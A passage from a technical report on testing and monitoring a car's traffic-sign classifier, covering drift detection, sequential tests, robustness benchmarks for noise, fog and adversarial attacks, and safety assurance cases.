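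| Change in the pictures | Dataset | ATC | Agreement | Methods above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated corruptions | CIFAR-10-C | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 of 10 |
| Simulated corruptions | ImageNet-C | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 of 10 |
| New camera locations | iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 of 10 |
| New hospitals | Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 of 10 |
| Worst-served group of patients | CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 of 10 |

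These numbers are only indirect evidence about the sign reader, because they come from ranking many models in one setting rather than following one model over time. A method that works well on simulated fog could also fail after a real change. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), an alarm based on the highest softmax score had a balanced accuracy of 94%, but that test also used corruptions, so the same caution applies.

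Confident errors are one likely cause of the failures. Yu and colleagues give the example of classifiers that learned to associate blond hair with women and so confidently label blond men as not blond. Confidence-based estimates are useful for deciding when to collect labels, but can't replace the labels.

### Small labelled audits

In an audit, people label a random sample of recent pictures and compare their labels with the classifier's. The carmaker's drift claim already includes a monthly audit of 1,000 pictures, with an alarm at more than 28 errors. Each audit needs a fresh random sample. If the carmaker always took 900 pictures from cities and 100 from motorways, it would miss a fall in overall accuracy caused by more motorway driving.

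Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the pictures that look most unlike the reference. This quickly shows whether a shift is harmful, but it gives a poor estimate of overall accuracy because the sample isn't random. The carmaker could do both and report the results separately.

Audits matter most where nobody checks the classifier's work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that would report X-rays as normal without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of them. If they re-read 300 and find no missed abnormalities, the true rate of missed abnormalities is probably below 1%. A hospital with 1,000 such X-rays a day could still miss up to ten patients daily. This audit also doesn't measure how often the system flags healthy patients as ill.

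### Testing every month without constant false alarms

If the error rate is exactly 2%, the carmaker's audit has about a 3% chance of a false alarm each month. Over ten years, the chance of at least one is 97%. Making each test stricter would reduce false alarms but delay real alarms.

Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, present one that ignores harmless drift. It raises an alarm only when the evidence shows that

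$$R_{\text{now}}>R_{\text{ref}}+\tau$$

where $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the error rate on the reference data, $R_{\text{now}}$ is the current one and $\tau$ is the largest acceptable increase. The chance that it *ever* gives a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however often anyone looks at the results. It needs correct labels, but they can arrive late. In a test on handwritten digits, the only corruption that consistently caused an alarm was shifting and distorting the digits, which looks fairly harmless to a person.

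The principle is easier to see as a bet against the claim that the sign reader's error rate is at most 2%. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money. After each labelled picture, it multiplies the money by 0.04/0.02 = 2 if the classifier was wrong, and by 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98 if it was right. If the error rate really is 2%, the average multiplier is

$$0.02\times\frac{0.04}{0.02}+0.98\times\frac{0.96}{0.98}=1$$

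so the money does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The monitor can therefore raise an alarm at 20 units.

If the error rate is 4% from the start, the money reaches 20 units after about 380 labelled pictures on average, which takes less than two weeks at 1,000 a month. At 3%, it takes about 3,800 pictures, or nearly four months. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) proves more generally that the expected delay gets shorter as the shift becomes more harmful.

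While the classifier works well, the monitor keeps losing money on this bet, and after a good year it would have almost nothing left to bet with when a problem began. It therefore has to keep starting new bets, and the guarantee then applies to the average time between false alarms. If the monitor starts a bet at every picture and raises the alarm at 120,000 units, a false alarm will come on average no more than once in 120,000 pictures, or ten years. Detecting a rise to 4% then takes about 1,500 pictures, or six weeks.

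Newer methods apply similar tests without labels. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes one from 2024 that replaces the true errors with those predicted by a second model, so the result depends on how good that model is. When Badea and colleagues tried a simplified version, their error predictor explained less than 10% of the variation between images, too little for a fair test of the method.

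Operators may not know in advance what kind of change to look for. The monitor in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) updates its estimate of the change as new data arrive. On three real datasets, it detected shifts faster than fixed monitors with the same false-alarm level.

### What hospitals have found

Reports from deployed systems suggest that simple checks find many of the problems. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring of 17 imaging algorithms at the Mayo Clinic. Most of these algorithms outline organs or process scans rather than assign labels, but they depend on the same kind of incoming images as a classifier.

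Two algorithms stopped receiving scans, one because someone had changed the text description that the system used to select them, and the other because the technical infrastructure had changed. The staff noticed because the weekly number of runs had fallen to zero. A test that compares images from two time windows can't detect this if the second window is empty.

A third algorithm, which outlines arteries in the head and neck, began to fail on scans from a new type of CT scanner. The failures were caused by the larger images and thinner slices that these scanners often produce, not by the scanners themselves. The team stopped sending such scans to the algorithm and started work on a new model. The error reports had looked unrelated until the team analysed them together in an annual review.

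Software updates can matter as much as new machines. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* tested models for diagnosing breast cancer after an update to ultrasound software, and only some of them still performed well. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, a KS test detected a change of X-ray equipment maker, and the classifier's performance also fell. The carmaker should therefore record the camera model and software version with every picture and check them before trying more complicated methods.

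### Attacks on the monitor

Drift tests measure aggregate changes, so an attacker can evade them by altering only a few pictures. Altering ten pictures in a window of 1,000 changes the KS gap by at most 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.086. The monthly audit is also unlikely to catch a single doctored sign. If that sign appears in one of every million pictures from the fleet, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including it.

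The carmaker needs to track how each sign is classified. If cars have classified the sign at a junction as "stop" for two years and then several classify it as "speed limit", someone should look at the images, regardless of the averages.

Out-of-distribution detectors also work on individual pictures, scoring how unlike the training data each one is and flagging it if the score passes a threshold. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 detectors on adversarial examples and rated only two as even partly robust. Both measure how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures. The attacks were aimed only at the classifier, so an adaptive attack that also targeted the detector would probably do better.

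Rabanser and colleagues detected 83% of their FGSM shifts with 1,000 pictures, but they had altered at least a tenth of the pictures, and their attack was not designed to evade the monitor. They say they do not offer their method as a defence against attackers. An attacker trying to evade the monitor can change the inputs slowly. If the monitor compares each month only with the previous one, a gap of 0.03 a month never triggers an alarm but can add up to 0.36 in a year. The carmaker should therefore also compare each month with a fixed reference from launch.

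A fixed reference doesn't remove every blind spot. Hinder and colleagues proved that common two-window tests can miss some changes entirely, even with unlimited data. Their experiments agreed with the theory in all but one case. Combining tests with different windows leaves fewer blind spots, and tests that look for change within a single window avoid this weakness.

Attackers may also set off the alarm deliberately. In the identity service described earlier, someone with 50 accounts can upload 5,000 pictures a day. If honest users upload 50,000, the attacker supplies about 9% of the pictures, which can be just enough to exceed the 0.086 threshold. After a few false alarms, the staff may raise the threshold or start ignoring the alarm. If the service automatically retrains on unusual pictures, the attacker can also poison the training data. Limiting how many pictures each account can contribute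 to a window reduces both risks.

Few researchers have tested classifiers and drift detectors together under attack. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) did so for malware in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* and found that attacks designed for classifiers worked differently on drift detectors. Testing only the classifier therefore doesn't reliably predict how the drift detector will behave. The same may well be true of images, but their experiments don't establish it.

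### What an alarm should trigger

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm as a sign that the operator may need to stop using the model and retrain it. That is reasonable when the alarm comes from measured errors, but too drastic when it only means that the pictures look different. The carmaker could match its response to the evidence:

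| Alarm | First response |
|---|---|
| Far fewer pictures than usual, or an unknown camera version | Check the cameras, software and data connection |
| Drift in features or scores | Label an extra random sample from the affected cars within a few days |
| More than 28 errors in the monthly audit | Restrict the function within seven days and investigate |
| Sudden change in the label of one sign | Save the pictures, inspect the sign and inform the security team |

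The extra sample has to be large enough to give a useful estimate of the error rate. If the team labels 50 images and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 6%.

*PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends finding the precise cause before changing the model. Retraining would not have helped the Mayo Clinic's algorithm whose scans had stopped arriving. If the carmaker changes the classifier, it should repeat all the pre-release tests, as the checklist also advises. The attack tests should be repeated too, because a model retrained on snowy signs may have become easier to fool.

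Someone must also have the authority to act. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that many institutions use AI without a sustainable way to monitor it, and recommends named owners and "stop rules". For the sign reader, one named engineer should be able to switch off automatic braking for signs without the sales department's agreement.

After the investigation, the carmaker may want to use the new pictures as its reference, so that a harmless change doesn't set off the same alarm every month. It should do this only after an audit on labelled pictures has shown that accuracy is still acceptable. Otherwise the monitor will treat the faulty behaviour as normal.

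## What one kind of result says about the others

The full set of tests is expensive, so the carmaker would like a good score on one test to predict a good score on another. For a linear classifier, the simplest kind, a short calculation shows when a test with random changes can predict the result of an attack.

### Random changes and attacks

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If it has only two labels, it outputs "stop sign" when the total is positive and "speed limit" when it is negative. Suppose a tester tosses a coin for every pixel value and moves it up or down by $\varepsilon$. Most of the effects cancel out, and the score typically shifts by about

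$$\varepsilon\|w\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where $w$ is the list of weights. An attacker with the same budget picks the harmful direction for every value. Nothing cancels out, and the score shifts by

$$\varepsilon\|w\|_1=\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|$$

If all 150,528 weights for a 224 by 224 colour picture are the same size, the attacker's shift is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 388, times the typical random one. Suppose the attacker needs only half the budget to change the label of a stop sign. A random change would have to shift the score by 194 times the typical amount to do the same. That will never happen in practice, so the classifier would pass every random test on this picture and still fail the attack. The ratio is smaller for a classifier that relies on fewer values, falling to 10 if 100 weights are equal and the rest are zero.

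Random noise is more informative when it is much stronger than the attack. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a linear classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of a picture's noisy copies, its nearest error is at an L2 distance of

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

The geometry is the same as in randomised smoothing. If noise with $\sigma=0.1$ causes errors on 1% of noisy copies, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this noise has a typical L2 norm of 5.54, and the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

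The same formula shows that a perfect score on noisy images is weak evidence that a classifier has no errors nearby. A linear classifier has no error within an L2 distance of 0.5 only if it mislabels at most about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. ImageNet-C contains only 75 altered copies of each picture, which is too few to measure such a low error rate.

Many deep networks are roughly linear close to a picture, although they are not linear overall. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, Ford and colleagues found the noise strength at which 1% of a picture's noisy copies got a wrong label, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction, but individual pictures can be far from it. For a photograph of a panda, the linear formula predicted the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack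 found one at 0.189. Another attack, which accepted any wrong label, succeeded at 0.024.

One part of the result holds for every classifier. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies is misclassified, and $\mu$ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the clean original may be closer to an error than this or further away.

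There are also networks that resist small attacks without being more accurate in noise, including a classifier of handwritten digits that Ford and colleagues found. A noise test therefore can't replace an attack, but it is an easy check on a new defence. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that had appeared to work only because of gradient masking, and none improved accuracy in noise. If a defence seems to stop attacks but doesn't improve accuracy in noise, the carmaker should check for masking.

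### The German traffic-sign study

The published test closest to the carmaker's comes from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and the Swiss company LatticeFlow. In *Robustness testing of AI systems*, Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021) trained two classifiers on 39,209 pictures of German road signs, each with one of 43 labels, and tested them on another 12,630.

The "pre-trained" model was Inception-v3, already trained on ImageNet. It takes 299 by 299 pixel images and had a clean accuracy of 99.0%. The "self-trained" model was a smaller version without pre-training. It takes 32 by 32 pixel images and had a clean accuracy of 97.4%. Training for both used random crops, rotations of up to 15 degrees and small colour changes.

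Among the pictures that the model labels correctly when unchanged, the study's robustness score is the share that it still labels correctly under every allowed change. A score of 86.5% for rotations of up to 15 degrees, for example, means that the testers found a rotation that made the label wrong for 13.5% of these pictures. The score therefore resembles robust accuracy, although most of the changes could happen by accident.

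| Allowed change | Self-trained (%) | Pre-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 95.5 | 98.8 |
| Rotation | 97.6 | 99.5 |
| Scaling | 89.0 | 96.9 |
| Hue | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Uniform brightness | 93.9 | 96.6 |
| Adaptive brightness | 37.4 | 56.1 |
| A few pixels (L0) | 61.3 | 96.8 |
| Every pixel slightly (L∞) | 53.5 | 2.1 |
| One sticker | 33.8 | 27.2 |

A carmaker that chose between these models by their accuracy on clean and noisy images would pick the pre-trained one, which misclassifies nearly every image in the L∞ test.

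Input size may explain part of this reversal, because the pre-trained model receives about 87 times as many pixel values. In the linear example with equal weights, the worst change is 55 times the typical random one for the smaller picture and 518 times for the larger. Berghoff and colleagues say they took resolution into account to keep it from distorting the results. But the models also differ in size and pre-training, so comparing the two can't separate the causes.

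The original photographs were between 25 and 266 pixels high, so the software had to enlarge most of them for the pre-trained model. An attacker who can alter a picture only before this enlargement can change far fewer pixel values. The carmaker should therefore make its adversarial changes at the stage of processing where an attacker could make them under its threat model.

The two brightness tests show how much a result depends on which changes the search is allowed to make. Uniform brightness raises or lowers the whole picture by the same amount, while adaptive brightness can lighten some parts and darken others, as shadows and reflections do. For a linear classifier whose weights add up to +3, −2, +1 and −2 in the four quarters of the picture, raising every value by $\varepsilon$ leaves the score unchanged because the weights sum to zero. Raising some quarters and lowering others by $\varepsilon$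 can shift the score by $8\varepsilon$. An L∞ attack can raise or lower each value separately.

In the sticker test, the testers varied the position, size and angle of one ordinary sticker on the sign. They found a harmful placement for about two thirds of the pictures with the self-trained model and nearly three quarters with the pre-trained one. These results don't show how often a randomly placed sticker would cause an error. That rate would matter more for the carmaker's reliability estimate than for its attack claim.

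In one test, combining two changes produced new failures. The score was 94.7% for translation (shifting the sign within the picture), 93.0% for scaling and 85.5% for both together. This scaling score matches neither model's score in the table, so the limits on the change were probably different. At most 12.3% of the pictures (5.3% + 7.0%) failed at least one of the separate tests, but 14.5% failed the combined test, so at least 2.2% passed both separate tests and failed only the combined one. For rotation with blur, the combined score was 93.5%, and the separate failures could account for all the errors.

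Berghoff and colleagues trained both models with limited resources and expected carmakers' own models to do better. They also expected specialised attacks to lower the scores further. The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a current product would perform, but the reversal between noise and L∞ is enough to show that one does not always predict the other.

### Training against one kind of failure

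A carmaker that retrains its classifier to resist attacks needs to know how the retraining affects the classifier's performance in fog. Experiments that change only the training method give better evidence of this effect than comparisons between unrelated models.

Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training and training on noisy images both improved average accuracy on the CIFAR-10 version of the ImageNet-C corruptions, but adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%. On ImageNet, training on noise raised accuracy on Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5% but lowered it on fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. Some of the gain disappeared when they tested on the published files, which are slightly compressed. Accuracy on Gaussian noise was then 40.3% with noise training and 36.6% with standard training.

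The budget used in adversarial training strongly affects accuracy on corrupted pictures. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with different L∞ budgets. Its accuracy on corrupted pictures was 74.6% with standard training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the usual 8/255. A larger budget lowers clean accuracy, and at 8/255 that loss cancels the benefit. The classifier that best resists attacks is therefore unlikely to do best on corrupted pictures.

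Even with the small perturbation budget, adversarial training helped much less on larger images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, L∞ training raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 47.7%, and L2 training raised it to 48.4%. On CIFAR-10, adding noise to half of the training images gave 85.0%, more than either kind of adversarial training, although the test corruptions also included noise.

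Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for these trade-offs in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine detail. Random noise contains much more high-frequency change than natural pictures do, while fog and reduced contrast mainly affect low frequencies. A network trained on noisy or adversarial pictures relies less on fine detail and more on the low frequencies, which fog disturbs.

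Yin and colleagues added noise restricted to certain frequencies. With noise in only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either the network trained on noise or the one trained on adversarial examples. With high-frequency noise, both of those networks did far better than the ordinary one.

The frequency explanation has limits. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog evidently has structure beyond its mix of frequencies. The trade-off is avoidable, at least for corruptions, because training with AutoAugment, a varied mixture of image changes, improved accuracy on nearly all of them.

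These results support the carmaker's decision to make separate claims about fog and attacks. They also show why it has to repeat all its tests after retraining, and suggest starting with the fog and contrast tests.

### Simulated and natural changes

The carmaker simulates corruptions, but after release its classifier will encounter changes that nobody simulated. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested whether classifiers that handle simulated changes also handle natural ones, such as new photographs of the same kinds of object. They ran 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions.

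Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so the researchers first removed the effect of clean accuracy. They call what remains effective robustness:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the changed test, and $\beta$ is the accuracy that ordinary classifiers with the same standard accuracy usually get on the changed test. If classifiers with 90% on the standard test usually get 80% on new photographs, a classifier that gets 90% and 83% has an effective robustness of 3 points.

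Their main comparison used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected to replicate the original ImageNet test set. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and at −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks. A classifier that does unusually well on simulated fog and noise may therefore have no advantage on new photographs.

Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs much better. Among ordinary classifiers, the prediction was almost perfect for ImageNetV2, although accuracy on its new photographs was always lower. The carmaker can use this relationship to rank candidates, but it can't assume that a classifier with 98% accuracy on the old photographs will get 98% on the new ones.

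Some simulations can still be useful despite the weak correlations. The corruption score was an average over many types, and some, such as blur and brightness, predicted natural changes better than others. Adversarially trained classifiers also had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a video test in which the label has to stay correct across similar frames, as it would for a car approaching a sign. But these classifiers were less accurate to begin with, and among ResNet-50 models their accuracy on the worst frames averaged 8.5 points below that of their ordinary counterparts.

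The matched photographs of real and simulated fog are therefore more useful to the carmaker than a higher average over many corruptions, because they test whether results on simulated fog carry over to real fog, as its claim requires. Even then, the result may not hold for thicker or thinner fog. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that a classifier's advantage at one strength of a change can disappear when the change becomes only slightly stronger, including for large pretrained models.

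### Attacks on changed pictures

The carmaker's claim about attacks covers stop signs throughout the operating domain, and an attacker can choose a foggy day. A typical attack test starts from the standard test pictures, so it may not cover attacks in fog.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, attacked 706 classifiers on pictures with natural changes and with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. AutoAttack would have taken too long for so many tests, so they used a faster attack that gives similar results. These are some of their results for CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

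| Classifier | Accuracy, standard pictures (%) | Accuracy, changed pictures (%) | Robust accuracy, standard pictures (%) | Robust accuracy, changed pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest robust accuracy on standard pictures | 93.2 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 44.4 |
| Small network with PGD training | 83.4 | 64.6 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| PLAT | 94.7 | 80.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

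CARD-Deck and PLAT (from Kireev and colleagues) are two leading methods in RobustBench's separate ranking for corruptions. On corrupted images, both are more accurate than the top classifier, yet almost every attack on them succeeds. This is the clearest evidence that a good corruption score can't support a claim about resistance to attackers.

For most changes, robust accuracy on standard pictures predicted robust accuracy on changed ones with an $R^2$ above 0.9 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). So the attack test is useful for ranking classifiers, but their robust accuracy can be much lower on changed pictures. Fog on CIFAR-10 reduced it by an average of 30 points. On ImageNet, a classifier with 10 points more robust accuracy on standard pictures had only about one point more in fog. The relationship was weaker for fog, contrast and noise than for other changes. One classifier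 lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, where the average loss was 9 points.

Extending the straight line to 100% robust accuracy on standard ImageNet pictures gives only 43% on changed ones. No tested classifier came close to 100%, so the 43% figure is better read as a warning about current methods than as an upper limit.

Li and colleagues also tried unfamiliar attacks on standard pictures. Results under one norm or budget predicted results under others fairly well, with an $R^2$ above 0.7. This is consistent with the large changes in ranking that Scionis and colleagues found, because the pool of 706 classifiers includes many weak ones that do badly under every norm, and an $R^2$ of 0.7 still allows the best twenty to change places. For attacks outside these norms, the relationship was often poor. L∞ results on CIFAR-10 had almost no relationship with resistance to StAdv, an attack that slightly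 bends the picture.

The carmaker should therefore run its attack on foggy and rainy pictures too, and set a separate pass mark for each condition. Drift creates the same problem after release. When the pictures changed, the top classifier in the table lost 17 points of ordinary accuracy and 26 points of robust accuracy. A monthly audit that finds few errors is evidence only of ordinary accuracy. If the drift tests show a lasting change in the pictures, the carmaker should repeat the attack tests on recent ones, even if it hasn't retrained the classifier.

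### Large pretrained models

Many developers now start from a large model pretrained on a huge collection of pictures. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 326 ImageNet classifiers, including many of this kind. Among the pretrained models, they found no statistically significant correlation between resistance to attacks and robustness to either corruptions or new domains such as sketches and silhouettes.

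The average differences between matched groups are more useful. The last three columns show the share of its clean accuracy that a classifier keeps under each test:

| Group | Clean accuracy (%) | Kept under attack (%) | Kept under corruption (%) | Kept in new domains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 ordinary models | 82 | 12 | 66 | 60 |
| The same, adversarially trained | 74 | 52 | 62 | 63 |
| 25 ordinary models | 81 | 16 | 67 | 58 |
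| The same, pretrained without labels and then fine-tuned | 84 | 24 | 73 | 73 |
| 24 ordinary models | 81 | 18 | 62 | 56 |
| Corresponding vision-language models | 74 | 10 | 60 | 100 |

Vision-language models, which learn from captioned pictures as CLIP does, lost no accuracy on the new domains, though they started at only 74%. On average they resisted attacks less well than the ordinary models, but the statistical evidence for this difference is weak. Pretraining without labels improved all four averages, so improving on one test doesn't have to mean doing worse on another.

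Hesse and colleagues also found that more accurate classifiers tended to resist attacks slightly better, although their own table shows that adversarial training lowers accuracy. These findings are compatible because the correlation is across existing classifiers, most of which had no adversarial training, whereas the table shows what happens when developers add it.

A long training recipe called A1 raised the share of accuracy kept under attack from 12% to 47% without adversarial training, but the share kept under corruption fell from 50% to 6%. Hesse and colleagues believe that the recipe moves the decision boundaries further from the images. Gradient masking could also explain the gain under attack, because their main measure uses only FGSM and PGD. They report very similar conclusions with AutoAttack, but a carmaker using such a model should still run the checks for masking.

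Making a pretrained model more resistant to small changes in an image can make it worse at classifying some unaltered photographs. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, including adversarially fine-tuned versions of CLIP. These versions did worse than standard CLIP on two kinds of unaltered photograph, correctly labelling 34.2% of ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally difficult pictures, and 31.6% of photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a handwritten label. SigLIP2, a newer family of models without this fine-tuning, did best overall.

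The misleading labels matter for a sign reader built on such a model. A vandal could put a sticker reading "speed limit 80" on a stop sign, without an algorithm or a carefully printed pattern. An L∞ test wouldn't reveal this weakness, and fine-tuning to pass that test might make it worse.

Robustness can also depend on details that have little to do with the training data. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that CLIP's vision transformers were especially weak under Gaussian noise, and that changing the constants used to rescale pixel values before they enter the network made them more robust. The choice of data still matters. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared four CLIP models with the same architecture and found that more data brought little benefit without careful selection. On two of the attacks, a model trained on 400 million examples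 did better than one trained on the larger collection. The carmaker therefore can't rely on another team's robustness results just because both products use CLIP.

### Combining the tests in one benchmark

If separate scores predict each other poorly, one solution is to measure them together. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) combines five kinds of picture: clean, corrupted, adversarial, pictures of unfamiliar objects, and unrecognisable ones such as scrambled pixels. The classifier may reject a picture if its confidence is below a threshold. The tester sets this threshold so that the classifier accepts 95% of the clean pictures it labels correctly, and uses the same threshold for all five kinds.

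The classifier gets credit for accepting a picture that it labels correctly and for rejecting one that it would have labelled wrongly. Pictures of unfamiliar objects have no correct label, so it should reject them all. Suppose the sign reader handles 100 foggy signs like this:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 80 | 5 |
| Label wrong | 6 | 9 |

Its score is 80 + 9 = 89%, while its ordinary accuracy is 85%. The final score is the average over the five kinds of picture, so adding more test sets of one kind doesn't give that kind more weight.

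Spratling found that the worst results were almost always on adversarial or unrecognisable images. A benchmark with only clean, corrupted and unfamiliar images would not have revealed these weaknesses.

The final score is an average, so it can hide the one weakness that an attacker would use. The scoring rule also counts it as a success when the classifier rejects an image it would have misclassified, but an attacker who wants the car to ignore a stop sign may only need to make the classifier reject it. The carmaker can adopt the five kinds of picture and the single threshold, but it should keep the five scores separate and count a rejected stop sign as a failure unless another part of the car handles it.

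### Which inferences the evidence supports

| What the carmaker knows | What it might want to infer | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier makes errors in random noise | Small adversarial changes exist | Usually, but the distance for one picture may be far from the linear estimate |
| It makes no errors in random noise | It resists attacks | No |
| A defence stops attacks but doesn't help in noise | The attack test may be faulty | Yes, as a reason to check for gradient masking |
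| It does well on noise | It does well in fog | No, and training on noise can make fog results worse |
| It passes each corruption test separately | It passes when they occur together | No |
| It has a high corruption score | It resists attacks | No, since leading methods for corruptions can have almost no robust accuracy |
| It resists L∞ attacks | It resists other norms | Partly, for separating weak classifiers from strong ones |
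| It resists L∞ attacks | It resists stickers, bending or misleading words | No |
| It has the highest robust accuracy on standard pictures | It will also rank highly on changed pictures | Often, but less reliably in fog, noise and low contrast |
| It reaches the pass mark for attacks in clear weather | It reaches it in fog | No |
| It is unusually robust to simulated corruptions | It will be unusually robust to natural changes | Only weakly, unless real pictures confirm that particular simulation |
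| It has higher clean accuracy than a rival | It will be more accurate on similar new photographs | Usually for the ranking, but not for the exact accuracy |
| Its monthly audit still finds few errors after drift | Its earlier attack results still hold | No |

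## Building the security argument from the test results

"Nine errors on 1,000 foggy stop signs" is a fact about one test. To turn it into a claim about cars on the road, the carmaker needs an assurance case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the parts of a case written with a method called Assurance 2.0. For the claim about fog, they might look like this:

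| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier labels at least 98% of stop signs correctly in fog at 100 metres' visibility |
| Evidence | It made nine errors on 1,000 different signs in simulated fog |
| Argument | The signs were a random sample from the operating domain, and nine is below the limit of 12 |
| Side claim, which supports the argument | Simulated fog affects the classifier as much as real fog does |
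| Defeater, a reason to doubt any of the above | The developers had seen the test pictures |

This claim is one of several that support a top claim about the whole car. The carmaker limits the car to one missed stop sign in 500 in fog, and relies on the map to catch nine out of ten of the classifier's errors. If the map catches only half, the car could miss one sign in 100, and the top claim then fails even though the classifier passed its test.

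A security case also needs sub-claims that no test on images can support, because an attacker who can replace the classifier's file doesn't need adversarial examples. According to the US National Academies, the most likely risks to an AI system come from cyber access to its data, model, software or output.

### Recording the doubts

People who have built a system tend to look for evidence in its favour. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, therefore asks developers to search for reasons to doubt their argument, called defeaters, and record how they dealt with them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a developer can refute a doubt, reduce it, or accept it as a residual risk. If someone suspects that the developers had seen the test pictures, the carmaker could check the access records or repeat the test with new pictures. Under this method, practitioners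 decide how much confidence is enough, so they can accept too much risk even when the case is well structured.

A doubt that the carmaker has dismissed may become relevant again. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for dismissing it and the assumption behind that decision. Suppose the carmaker ignores stickers that cover more than 5% of a sign because road inspectors remove them within a week. If the inspectors later come only once a year, the carmaker can use the record to find which claim to reconsider.

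### AMLAS and a published safety case

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for building an assurance case for a machine-learning component. Engineers first decide what the whole system needs from the component, such as recognising pedestrians when the car is 50 metres from a crossing. They turn this into measurable requirements for the model. They then prepare the data, train the model, verify it on data the developers have never seen, and test it in the complete system. Each stage produces its own evidence and argument.

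Much adversarial evidence loses its value at the second stage. Hawkins and colleagues point out that users learn little about how a network will perform in rain from a proof that it tolerates changes of up to 0.06 in every pixel value. The carmaker has to explain why a limit on pixel changes matters for the car, or present the result as only a repeatable laboratory test.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that engineers have set the right system requirements. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that the evidence is expensive to produce and that the method mainly covers development. The criticism about development is only partly fair, because AMLAS requires developers to monitor key assumptions during use and to repeat the deployment stage for every update. But *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the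 Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) notes that AMLAS does not discuss software support for keeping the assurance case up to date.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulator. One requirement limited false alarms, because braking for no reason is dangerous. The model alone failed it. The researchers then added a second network that rejects pictures unlike the training data, and all the requirements in this table were met on the verification pictures:

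| Measure | Limit (%) | Model alone (%) | With the second network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per picture, within 80 metres | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 metres | 7 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
| Runs of five frames with at least two misses, within 80 metres | 3 | 0.13 | 2.3 |

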